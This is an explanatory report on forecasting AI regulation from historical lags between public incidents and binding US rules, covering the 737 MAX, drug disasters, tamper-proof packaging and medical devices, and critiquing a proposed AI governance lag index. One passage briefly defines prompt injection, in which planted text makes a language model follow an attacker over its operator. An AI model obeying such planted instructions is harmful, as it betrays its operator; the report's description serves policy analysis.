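# Forecasting AI regulation from the historical lag between incidents and binding rules

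## What does the lag between an incident and a binding rule measure?

Governments write much of their safety law after something has gone wrong in public. The regulatory lag is the time between an incident, such as a medicine killing patients or an airliner crashing, and a new legal duty for companies in that industry. US authorities have sometimes acted within days, sometimes after decades and sometimes never. People forecasting AI regulation face a similar question. If an AI system causes harm and the whole country hears about it, when will companies have a legal duty to address it?

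One way to forecast how soon an AI incident will lead to a binding rule is to look at how long governments took in the past. A forecaster picks a set of past cases that resemble the new one (the reference class) and works out how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in that set (the base rate). In a made-up example where four out of ten comparable scandals produced a law within two years, the forecaster would start from 40% and adjust up or down for whatever is special about the new case. The estimate depends on which cases are in the set and on which events mark the start and end of each lag. The choice of start and end events can change the measured lag for a single disaster from days to years.

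An incident is a publicly known event, or cluster of events, in which a product or system caused or nearly caused harm. A research paper describing a weakness is not an incident. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order that a company must obey under penalty. Official guidance, company pledges and bills that have not passed do not count.

### The two routes to a rule

In the United States, Congress can make a federal rule by passing a statute, or an agency can make one by issuing a regulation, but only under powers that an earlier statute gives it. *The Federal Rulemaking Process*, from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research office, explains that an accident can prompt either one.

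Some disasters lead to a statute and then to agency regulations, so the lag has two parts: the time from the disaster to the statute, and the time from the statute to the regulations. After chemical releases at plants in Bhopal, India, and in West Virginia, Congress passed a 1986 statute requiring certain facilities to report the toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency then wrote the detailed regulations, and later used its new power to add more than 300 substances to the list of chemicals that must be reported.

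Congress can limit the wait between a law and the rules that implement it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* gives the example of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed in response to the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, which gave the Coast Guard one year to issue standards for tank-monitoring devices. A food-labelling law of the same year provided that the agency's proposed rules would become binding if it had no final rules after 24 months. Where Congress has imposed no clear duty to act, outsiders can do little to force an agency to act. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, the Interior Department began reviewing its environmental procedures for offshore drilling in October 2011 and then took no further action. The Center for Biological Diversity sued, but the court held that it could not compel a decision, despite a delay of more than six years.

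Agencies ordinarily make rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments, commonly for at least 30 days. After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule with a statement of its reasons. The rule normally cannot take effect for another 30 days. The agency also has to gather evidence and draft the text, and significant rules must pass a review in the White House budget office. The whole process takes one to two years on average.

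An agency that cannot wait may skip the proposal if it finds "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and publishes that finding with the rule. Immediate danger is the classic ground. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), the attorney general's manual on the Act, published at about the same time as the statute, already included an example of that kind. The agency usually issues an interim final rule, which binds companies at once, and takes comments afterwards.

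Mad cow disease shows how quickly a binding rule can follow an incident. On 23 December 2003 the authorities confirmed the disease in a dairy cow in Washington State. Twenty days later, on 12 January 2004, the Agriculture Department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) published *Prohibition of the Use of Specified Risk Materials for Human Food* (2004), an interim final rule against using cattle brains, spinal cords and similar tissue as food. FSIS (2007) published the permanent version on 13 July 2007, about three and a half years after the diagnosis.

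Coghlan (2025), in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, notes that courts sometimes reject an agency's finding that it has good cause to skip advance notice and comment, and may strike down the rule. They are less likely to do so when the agency takes comments after publication and then issues a replacement. Despite this risk, about 71% of the major interim final rules that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025 cited good cause, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

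Three agencies handled most of the historical cases below. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco and most food. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) regulates meat, poultry and egg products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates thousands of other types of consumer product. It regained its quorum, the number of members it needs to take votes, only on 8 September 2026, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

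### Where the count starts and ends

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an unusually well-documented example of how much the measured lag depends on the choice of dates. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases an automated system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Four binding acts followed in the United States, three from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and one from Congress, and the lag could be measured to any of them.

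| Binding act | Date | Time since Lion Air crash | Time since Ethiopian crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive adding a procedure to the flight manual | 7 November 2018 | 9 days | (earlier) |
| Emergency order grounding the aircraft | 13 March 2019 | 135 days | 3 days |
| Directive requiring design changes | 18 November 2020 | about 25 months | about 20 months |
| Statute reforming aircraft certification | 27 December 2020 | about 26 months | about 22 months |

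A short lag, such as the nine days between the first 737 MAX crash and the FAA's directive, shows that a government imposed a duty quickly, but not whether the duty was adequate. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the FAA waived notice and comment for good cause and estimated that compliance would cost $3,825 in total for all 45 US-registered aircraft. The new flight-manual procedure did not prevent the second crash. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, reports that within weeks of issuing the directive the FAA had calculated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 crashes over its life without a software redesign, and had concluded that the manual change would hold the risk down only until July 2019.

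It can also be hard to tell whether an incident caused a rule. The November directive does not mention the Lion Air crash, and the FAA attributed the directive to an analysis by the manufacturer. Elias later treated it as part of the response to the crash, which seems right, but a researcher relying only on its text could leave it out.

The grounding raises a different problem, because its lag is either three days or 135 days, depending on which crash it is counted from. According to the dated log in FAA (2021), the agency's review still provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" on 12 March 2019. The agency grounded them the next day. In the order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the acting administrator explained that new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking indicated similarities between the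 two accidents. The three-day lag is therefore the better measure of how fast the agency moved once it suspected a shared cause, while the 135-day lag measures how long the aircraft kept flying after the fault first killed people.

The lag could be measured from an even earlier date. An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which Elias summarises, found that Boeing had known since August 2017 that some of the aircraft lacked a cockpit warning for the sensor failure that could set off the nose-down commands. Boeing never formally notified the FAA, though it included the finding in certification papers that October. The grounding came 19 months after Boeing's discovery. Outsiders could not have measured this lag at the time, because the audit was not published until June 2020.

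In the cases that follow, the clock starts when the incident became widely known across the country, mainly because a forecaster looking at a new AI incident can see the headlines but not the early injuries and expert warnings, which often come to light years later. The lag therefore measures how quickly governments respond to publicity. It leaves out the years in which a product was already hurting people and specialists were already worried, so governments look quicker than they would to the first victims.

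The enactment lag runs from national publicity to the day the president signs a statute or an agency publishes a final rule. Interim final rules also count because companies must obey them at once, and so do emergency orders, from the day they are issued. The forecaster's question, however, was about the date companies must comply, and the time from national publicity to that date is the compliance lag. The enactment lag is still the better standard measure because a law has only one signature date but often has several compliance dates, which are spread over years and can be postponed. The report also gives the compliance lag wherever the two differ by much.

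The 737 MAX therefore has three enactment lags. Counting from the Lion Air crash, the manual change took 9 days, the grounding 135 days and the statute about 26 months. The statute's exact date comes from the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. Averaging the three lags would give a figure that matches none of these actions.

### The Governance Lag Index

Adrian Wedd's Governance Lag Index, an attempt to measure the same kind of delay for AI, goes wrong at several of these points. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, assigns four dates to a failure: when someone first documented it, when a non-binding framework first addressed it, when a legislature enacted a law, and when a regulator could enforce that law. Writing the dates down separately is a good habit. The index then adds up the gaps:

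GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

Each middle date is added once and subtracted once, so both cancel and leave T_enforce − T_doc. The index is therefore the same whether regulators publish a framework one day or five years after the first documentation.

The larger trouble is in the comparison. Wedd sets AI beside four older cases, and their clocks run between very different kinds of event.

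| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag Wedd reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash, October 2018 | Grounding order, March 2019 | about 4.5 months |
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant | Reactor accident, March 1979 | Shutdown of a reactor, July 1979 | about 4 months |
| Vioxx, a painkiller | Clinical trial data, 2000 | Drug safety statute, September 2007 | about 7 years |
| Lehman Brothers, a bank | Collapse, September 2008 | Volcker Rule on bank trading, July 2015 | about 82 months |
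| Prompt injection in AI | Research paper, September 2022 | Still open in March 2026 | more than 40 months |

The two short lags end when a regulator stops particular machines, while the two long ones end with a statute or with a regulation that came years after the statute. Wedd mentions that Congress enacted the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform behind the Volcker Rule, 22 months after Lehman's collapse. If the bank and aircraft lags are both counted to the statute, they are 22 months and about 26 months, so the apparent eighteen-fold gap disappears.

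The printed figures also don't follow from the formula. For the 737 MAX, the documentation column lists expert reports from 2019. One of them, by an international panel of aviation authorities, came out on 11 October, seven months after the grounding, so the formula gives a lag of about minus seven months. The printed figure of 4.5 months is counted from the crash instead.

The AI clock starts at an earlier stage than any of the others, because it starts with the 2022 paper describing prompt injection, which is not an incident in the sense used here. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in the text a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker and ignores its operator. Starting the aircraft's clock in the same way would mean going back to the first engineer who noticed what one bad sensor could do. Wedd also stops the AI clock only at an enforced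 law that specifically requires technical protection against this attack, a narrower test than the one applied to any of the older cases.

A later and larger version has the same problem. *How long does it take for a government to respond*, from Wedd's research project Failure-First, covers 90 AI events and gives a median lag of 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years. That median describes only the nine events that had reached enforcement, whose lags range from 65 days to more than eight years. The other 81 are censored, meaning that enforcement had not occurred by the time of counting, so we know only a minimum lag for each. For contrast, the project gives aviation a "typical regulatory response time" of 12 to 36 months, but that is how long a new aircraft type takes to get from application to approval, which isn't a response to an accident.

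Wedd calls the index a proposed metric that still needs validation, and Failure-First acknowledges in a companion brief that its sample of ten events is too small for statistical conclusions. The index is useful for showing how a lag figure can mislead, but the base rates that follow don't use its numbers.

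## How quickly did drug disasters lead to binding rules?

Binding rules followed five American drug disasters by between 37 days and three years. The table below gives the enactment lag for each. The count starts at the first reports for the elixir and at the first deaths for Tylenol, a few days before the harm became national news, because national warnings followed almost at once.

| Incident | Count starts | Harm in the United States | Binding rule | Enactment lag |
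|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 11 October 1937 | more than 100 deaths | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 | 257 days |
| Thalidomide | 15 July 1962 | 17 known cases of birth defects | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 10 October 1962 | 87 days |
| Tylenol poisonings | 29 September 1982 | 7 deaths | FDA packaging rule, 5 November 1982 | 37 days |
| Vioxx | 30 September 2004 | an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease | Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, 27 September 2007 | 1,092 days |
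| Contaminated steroid injections | 4 October 2012 | 64 deaths | Drug Quality and Security Act, 27 November 2013 | 419 days |

A disaster's toll doesn't predict how quickly a binding rule follows. The fastest rule followed seven deaths, and the slowest followed the largest estimated harm. In the three cases with short lags, the government had done much of the work before the disaster. A bill was already before Congress in 1937 and 1962, and the FDA already had the legal power it needed in 1982.

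### Elixir Sulfanilamide and a bill that had waited five years

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee did so with a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections that doctors had used safely as a tablet and a powder. Salesmen had reported demand for a liquid, and the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out the first of 633 shipments in early September.

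On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association. The association's laboratory identified the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October and sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to trace the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

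The FDA could seize the drug only because its label was false. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, publicly complained of having to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

Campbell already had a replacement law in mind. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, describes a bill that had been stalled in Congress for five years. It covered food standards, cosmetics, medical devices, factory inspections and false claims of cures. To win support, the FDA had exhibited products that the old law allowed, including a radium tonic that killed its users and an eyelash dye that blinded a woman. A reporter called the exhibition the American Chamber of Horrors. By 1937, Ballentine writes, legislators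 had settled most of their disagreements, but the bill was still stuck. One remaining dispute was over which agency should police drug advertising. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, industry and others insisted on the Federal Trade Commission, and this held up the bill until Congress clarified the commission's authority.

The deaths got the bill moving and changed its contents. Congress added a section requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. Franklin Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938. The new-drug section took effect that day, and most of the rest took effect at least a year later.

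The 257 days therefore measure how long Congress took to finish a nearly complete bill and add one section to it. They are weak evidence of how long it would have taken to write a food and drug law from scratch. The statute took five years from the start of the effort in 1933, and deaths and blindness caused by another drug, dinitrophenol, had not been enough to get it passed.

### Thalidomide, a disaster that mostly happened abroad

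In 1962 Congress amended the 1938 Act in response to thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had never approved. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal had developed the drug, which was sold in more than 40 countries, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The American licensee applied to the FDA for approval on 12 September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, reviewed the application, found the clinical evidence thin and wanted data on long-term toxicity. She kept refusing approval even though the company pressed her and her superiors hard.

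In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, told the manufacturer and then a medical meeting that he suspected thalidomide of causing severe malformations in babies. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of affected births at more than 10,000 worldwide. The United States was largely spared, but not as completely as the story of Kelsey's refusal suggests. While its US application was pending, the company seeking approval gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients in what the company called clinical trials. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects. This distribution did not need the agency's approval. Clarke explains in *50 Years* that drug makers routinely sent doctors new medicines to try out on patients.

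The bill that became law grew out of hearings on high drug prices, which Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959 as chair of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. His bill dealt with prices and competition as well as drug regulation, and by the summer of 1962 it was losing momentum. In July Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it. On 15 July the Washington Post ran Morton Mintz's front-page account of how Kelsey had kept the drug off the market. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments 87 days later, after the price controls had been dropped.

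The length of the lag depends on when Americans learned of the harm. It is 324 days counted from Lenz's announcement on 20 November 1961, and 87 days counted from Mintz's story in the Post. In *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, Mintz recalls that American newspapers had widely reported the harm abroad before his story. But he dates those reports to eight months after the company's application, which would be the spring of 1961, before Lenz had made his suspicion public. The Post story is the better starting point for a forecaster because thalidomide became a domestic political issue then. Specialists, and probably some newspaper readers, had already known of the harm for months.

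The law also included measures that thalidomide gave no reason for. Its best-known provision requires a manufacturer to prove that a drug works, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. Other clauses responded more directly to what had gone wrong. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) let the FDA insist on animal tests before any human trial and on a signed agreement from each doctor who handled an experimental drug. Companies had to make sure that trial patients were told what they were taking and consented, with some exceptions. Drugs now needed the agency's approval to reach the market, instead of being allowed on automatically after 60 days. The government could also suspend an approval immediately if it found an imminent hazard. Under the old law, according to Time's *New Drug Law*, getting a drug withdrawn had required a long legal procedure and proof of danger.

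Most of these drug provisions took effect on the day Kennedy signed the law. The new manufacturing standards, record-keeping duties and rules for trials took effect on 1 May 1963, so their compliance lag is 290 days. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide* gives 7 February 1963 as the effective date of the whole law. That doesn't match the statute, and it is probably the date a separate FDA regulation on drug trials took effect.

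### Tylenol and the 37-day rule

The fastest of the five rules needed no vote in Congress. On 29 September 1982, people around Chicago began to die after taking the painkiller Extra-Strength Tylenol. Someone had put cyanide into the capsules and returned the bottles to shop shelves, and seven people died. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* describes what followed. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the drug, recalled the bottles in the Chicago area on 1 October. Four days later it recalled every Tylenol product in the country, worth $100 million in total. FDA commissioner Arthur Hayes had appeared before a House subcommittee by 15 October (Hayes 1982, *Statement by Arthur Hull Hayes, Jr., M.D.*). The agency published a final rule on 5 November.

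The rule covered most medicines sold without a prescription. Each package had to have a barrier or indicator that would show if somebody had opened it, and a label telling buyers what to look for. FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) acknowledges that the Tylenol bottles had met every federal requirement in force at the time.

The FDA was able to issue the Tylenol rule in 37 days because it skipped the proposal stage, taking comments for 30 days after the final rule came out, and because it already had the authority. In its 1994 account, the agency based these packaging requirements partly on its power to set standards of good manufacturing practice for drugs, which Congress had given it in the 1962 amendments. The rule was therefore quick partly because of a statute that followed a different disaster twenty years earlier.

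The pharmaceutical industry also backed the government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982), published on the day of the rule. HeinOnline notes that drug companies had asked for federal action. Two days before the rule, Johnson & Johnson's *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982) thanked the health secretary and the FDA for how they had handled the poisonings.

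One good reason for the companies to want a federal rule was that local governments had started writing their own. *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (Hamm, 1983), a master's thesis in packaging, records that Cook County, which includes Chicago, approved an ordinance in early October requiring sealed containers, and that the city proposed a similar one. A company selling nationally could have faced a different requirement in every large market, but the federal rule overrode the local ones.

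Tamper-resistant packaging was also cheap. Seals, shrink bands and blister packs had been used for decades, mainly to prevent pilfering and the swapping of price-marked caps, and between 10% and 30% of the affected packages already had some such protection. The FDA estimated the running cost at one or two cents a package, or $20 million to $40 million a year for the industry. Johnson & Johnson's recall alone had involved stock worth several times that. Companies could pass the cost on to customers. Hamm's postal survey of manufacturers and packaging suppliers, backed by price checks in shops, found that prices had risen by more than the new packaging cost. Customers frightened of one brand of capsule also had reason to fear the others, so even a careful company gained if its rivals had to seal their bottles.

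The compliance lag was longer than 37 days. According to the follow-up notice in the Federal Register (1983), capsules, liquids and the other products most vulnerable to tampering had to be in the new packaging from 7 February 1983, 131 days after the first deaths. Tablets and suppositories followed on 5 May. Shops could sell old stock until 6 February 1984, more than 16 months after the poisonings. Hamm explains that the FDA staggered the dates because a single early deadline would have made every manufacturer compete for the same packaging machinery at once.

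Congress passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act in 1983, but it doesn't count as a binding rule here because it punishes people who tamper with products and puts no duty on companies.

The FDA took much longer to issue rules after later capsule poisonings. In 1986 three more people died from contaminated capsules. The agency published a stricter rule on 2 February 1989, roughly two to three years later, requiring either two protective features on the package or a seal on the capsule itself. In February 1991 two people in Washington State died after taking counterfeit Sudafed capsules containing cyanide. The FDA convened a task force and considered banning two-piece capsules, which the manufacturers' association opposed. In January 1994 it proposed requiring companies to seal all such capsules. The final rule, FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products*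 (1998), came out on 4 November 1998, more than seven and a half years after the deaths.

Here the agency, the type of product, the poison and the legal power were all the same, but the lag went from 37 days to years, partly because a different problem was left to fix. In 1982 there had been no requirement, and an obvious remedy was on the market. The 1991 packages already met the federal standard and showed plain signs of interference, including cut foil, mismatched lot numbers and capsules of the wrong size, but the victims hadn't noticed. Another packaging rule was a less obvious answer to that, and the FDA wrote it through the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure. A forecaster who had taken 37 days as the agency's normal speed would have been badly wrong both times.

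### Vioxx and the contaminated injections

When Vioxx and the contaminated steroid injections became national news, Congress had no bill ready and the FDA's powers were weak or in dispute. In each case, Congress took more than a year to pass a law.

Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, on 30 September 2004. A trial had shown that patients who took it for more than 18 months had about twice the risk of heart attack and stroke of patients on a placebo. An earlier trial, in 2000, had already suggested a higher risk of heart attack. The FDA could withdraw a drug from the market, but it could not order a company to change the label of a drug already on sale or, in most cases, to run another safety study. It had to negotiate, and a warning about heart risks did not reach the Vioxx label until April 2002. In 2005 David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and colleagues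 estimated in The Lancet that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States.

Senators held a hearing within two months of Vioxx's withdrawal. Senators Mike Enzi and Edward Kennedy introduced a drug safety bill in August 2006, and the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act became law in September 2007. The act let the FDA require safety studies after approval, order label changes and impose special conditions on the use of risky drugs, all powers it had lacked over Vioxx. Those powers took effect in March 2008, almost three and a half years after the withdrawal.

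The statute's signing date, 27 September 2007, probably had more to do with a budget deadline than with Vioxx, although Vioxx shaped much of the content. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and Congress has to renew the authority to collect them every five years. That authority was due to expire at the end of the month, and legislators attached the safety provisions to the renewal, which neither party nor the industry wanted to see fail. Wedd's seven-year figure for the same statute is longer because it starts at the 2000 trial.

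On 4 October 2012, federal health officials announced an outbreak of fungal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, among people who had received steroid injections for back pain. The New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, had made the steroid, which was contaminated with mould. A year later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 753 infected patients in 20 states, 64 of whom had died.

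Compounding means mixing a medicine to order, for example for a patient who is allergic to an ingredient in the standard product. Federal law exempted it from drug approval and from the manufacturing standards that apply to drug companies, and left regulation of the pharmacies mainly to the states. The Massachusetts firm was shipping thousands of vials to clinics around the country, much as a manufacturer would. The FDA had sent it a warning letter in 2006, but the agency's authority was uncertain because the Supreme Court had struck down the advertising limits in the federal compounding provision in 2002, and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest of the provision was still valid.

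The Drug Quality and Security Act, which Barack Obama signed on 27 November 2013, removed the disputed limits and so restored the provision. It also created a new kind of business, the outsourcing facility, which may supply compounded drugs in bulk without a prescription for each patient. In return, it has to follow manufacturing standards, admit FDA inspectors and report patient harm. Registration is voluntary, but a pharmacy that doesn't register may only fill individual prescriptions.

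The statute also created a national system for tracing medicines from factory to pharmacy. Drug companies and wholesalers wanted this system largely because California was about to impose its own, which the federal law overrode. They were in much the same position as the manufacturers who faced Cook County's rules after the Tylenol poisonings. The tracing requirements phased in over ten years, so a single compliance lag for the whole Act would mean little.

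### How long harmful medicines stay on sale

The five lags leave out the time before national publicity, but a much larger sample covers that period. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, World Health Organization lists, reference books and medical journals for prescription medicines that companies or governments took off the market because of side effects. They found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. For each, they looked up the year somebody first reported the harm in print and the year the drug was first withdrawn anywhere.

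The median gap before withdrawal was six years. A quarter of the drugs were withdrawn within about a year, while another quarter took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, and the middle half ranged from zero to eight. Vioxx was fairly typical, with about four years between the 2000 trial and its withdrawal.

These figures differ from enactment lags in both directions. The count starts much earlier, because a single case report in a journal is enough to start it, but it also stops early, at the first withdrawal in any country. Of the 462 medicines, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide, so patients in most places waited longer than the median suggests or are still waiting. Many withdrawals, including that of Vioxx, were the company's own decision and involved no binding rule. The sample also excludes harmful drugs that were never withdrawn.

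It is less clear whether withdrawals now follow reports of harm more quickly. First reports come sooner after a drug's launch than they used to, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that quicker reports were not associated with quicker withdrawals, and they conclude that the gap between the two has not shortened consistently. They also note that from 1985 onwards more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample. I would put limited weight on the three-year median for newer drugs.

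A drug launched in 2005 could enter the sample only if it was withdrawn within eight or nine years, so the sample omits longer lags for recent launches.

### The 1962 efficacy requirement and drugs already on sale

The longest lag in this history comes from the thalidomide law. From October 1962, it required companies to prove that new drugs worked. About 4,000 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone were still on the market. For two years, the law barred the FDA from withdrawing those approvals for lack of evidence that the drugs worked. It also exempted some older medicines that had never needed an application, as long as companies kept selling them for the same uses.

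The two years ran out in October 1964, before the review had started. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to judge the evidence. Thirty panels of six experts each reviewed some 3,400 formulations with about 16,000 approved uses, finishing in 1969. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then had to act on the ratings one group of drugs at a time, and companies could ask for hearings and go to court. By 1984, 22 years after the law, the FDA had finished 98% of the work and found about a third of the drugs ineffective.

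The remaining 2% has taken longer than everything before it. FDA policy allows drugs to stay on sale while their cases are open, so a company with a weak product has little reason to hurry. In *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, Karst (2016) published the FDA's answers to a congressional committee's question about what was left. Slightly fewer than 250 listed products still fell under open cases, and only about 50 of them had FDA approval.

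The FDA took almost 50 years to decide the case of one group of hormone combinations. It offered the manufacturers a hearing in September 1976, in *Certain Drugs Containing Fluoxymesterone and Ethinyl Estradiol* (1976), and issued another such notice in 2003. On 27 May 2026, after the companies had withdrawn their requests for a hearing, it issued its final decision that nobody had shown the products to be effective. In August the agency postponed the decision's effective date for the second time, according to the notice listed in ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026). FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists five proceedings that are still open 64 years after Kennedy signed the law, including one on amphetamines for obesity.

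## How long did medical device rules take after patients were harmed?

Binding rules came two to about seven years after the best-known medical device scandals. Congress passed the main US device law two years after the harm done by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, became public, and 14 years after the Kennedy administration first proposed a device bill. The FDA took just over seven years from its first public warning about pelvic mesh to a rule that put the product in its highest risk class. The European Union also took about seven years to replace its device rules after the scandal over PIP breast implants. In each case, companies then had more time to comply.

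### Devices without approval, 1938 to 1969

The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gave the FDA authority over medical devices but did not require anyone to check them before sale. The safety review that Congress added after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths covered only new drugs. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the agency could seize a dangerous or falsely labelled device, ask a court to stop its sale, or recommend a prosecution.

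Removing a harmful device after it had reached patients was slow. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975) gives the example of the Relaxicisor, a slimming machine that sent electric shocks through the muscles and could aggravate muscular and gastrointestinal disorders. Hundreds of thousands of people bought one. The FDA spent five years and about half a million dollars in court to get it off the market.

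In May 1962 the Kennedy administration proposed two bills, one on drugs and one that would have extended the drug approval system to devices. Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975, told a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010) that Congress, under pressure to respond to thalidomide, passed the drug bill alone and promised to deal with devices the following year. Congress did not pass the device law until 1976, 14 years after the bills were proposed.

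An incident can therefore delay a rule on a neighbouring problem by using up the attention that both needed. Thalidomide probably explains why Congress did nothing about devices in 1962, but a badly designed bill and a lack of outside pressure better explain the delay after that. Hutt himself thinks the 1962 device bill was unworkable, because it gave makers of every device already on sale 18 months, or 30 at most, to get approval from a small agency. Every president between 1962 and 1969 endorsed device legislation, but no bill came close to passing. Multinational Monitor attributes this to the lack of any organised group pushing for a law.

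Meanwhile, the FDA used its authority over drugs to regulate some devices. In 1968 a federal appeals court let it regulate a product for tying off blood vessels as a drug, and in 1969 the Supreme Court did the same for a laboratory disc that tests which antibiotic will work. The agency later classified contact lenses, pregnancy tests and bone cement as drugs. Until 1976, only devices regulated as drugs faced any review before sale.

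### The Cooper Committee and two Senate votes

In his *Special Message to the Congress on Consumer Protection* (1969), sent on 30 October, President Richard Nixon called for minimum standards for medical devices and for government clearance before sale in certain cases, but he wanted a study first. Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute, chaired the study group, which reported in September 1970.

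Cooper's group searched the scientific literature and found about 10,000 injuries from medical devices, of which 731 were fatal. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths and pacemakers for 89. Intrauterine devices, contraceptives that a doctor places in the womb, accounted for 10 deaths but about 8,000 injuries. These figures include only published cases, and they can't show how risky each device was without the number of patients who used it. Some of the heart patients who died would probably have died without the device too.

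The group recommended sorting devices into three classes by risk. The simplest would face only general rules, the middle class would have to meet performance standards, and the riskiest would need approval before sale. This plan was more workable than the 1962 bill and had wide support. At Senate hearings in 1973, every witness, including those from industry, agreed that the country needed a device law. The Senate passed one on 1 February 1974 and again in 1975, but the House did not act on its own bill until March 1976.

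The FDA tried to get the House to act faster. In an interview quoted in MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023), Hutt recalled that the agency set up a device bureau, inventoried the devices on the market and began sorting them into the three classes before Congress had passed the law that would require these steps. He dates the House's renewed interest to late 1974.

### The Dalkon Shield

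The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device, went on sale in late 1970, and about two million American women used it. According to EBSCO, officials at its maker, A.H. Robins, heard as early as 1972 that it might be linked to septic abortions (miscarriages with infection). In March 1973 an Arizona woman who had become pregnant while using one died of a septic abortion.

The danger became public in May 1974, with reports of seven such deaths, according to FDA Consumer's *News Highlights* (1975). Robins stopped selling the device on 27 June at the FDA's request but denied that it had caused the deaths, as *Latest News On Dalkon Shields* reported. Over the following year or so, the FDA received reports of nine more deaths and 245 septic abortions that the women survived.

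The FDA maintained that intrauterine devices as a group compared well with other contraceptives, and that the main danger came from leaving one in place during pregnancy. Its data were poor, and studies gave different complication rates. Most of these products were legally devices, so they needed no approval and nobody gathered reports of harm in one place. By 1975 the agency had heard of 43 deaths among users of intrauterine devices, 16 of them linked to the Dalkon Shield.

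President Gerald Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976. The table gives the lag from seven possible starting points.

| Count starts | Date | Time to the 1976 law |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy administration proposes a device bill | May 1962 | 14 years |
| Nixon's message to Congress | 30 October 1969 | 6 years 7 months |
| Cooper's group reports | September 1970 | 5 years 8 months |
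| Robins hears of a possible link to septic abortions | 1972 | about 4 years |
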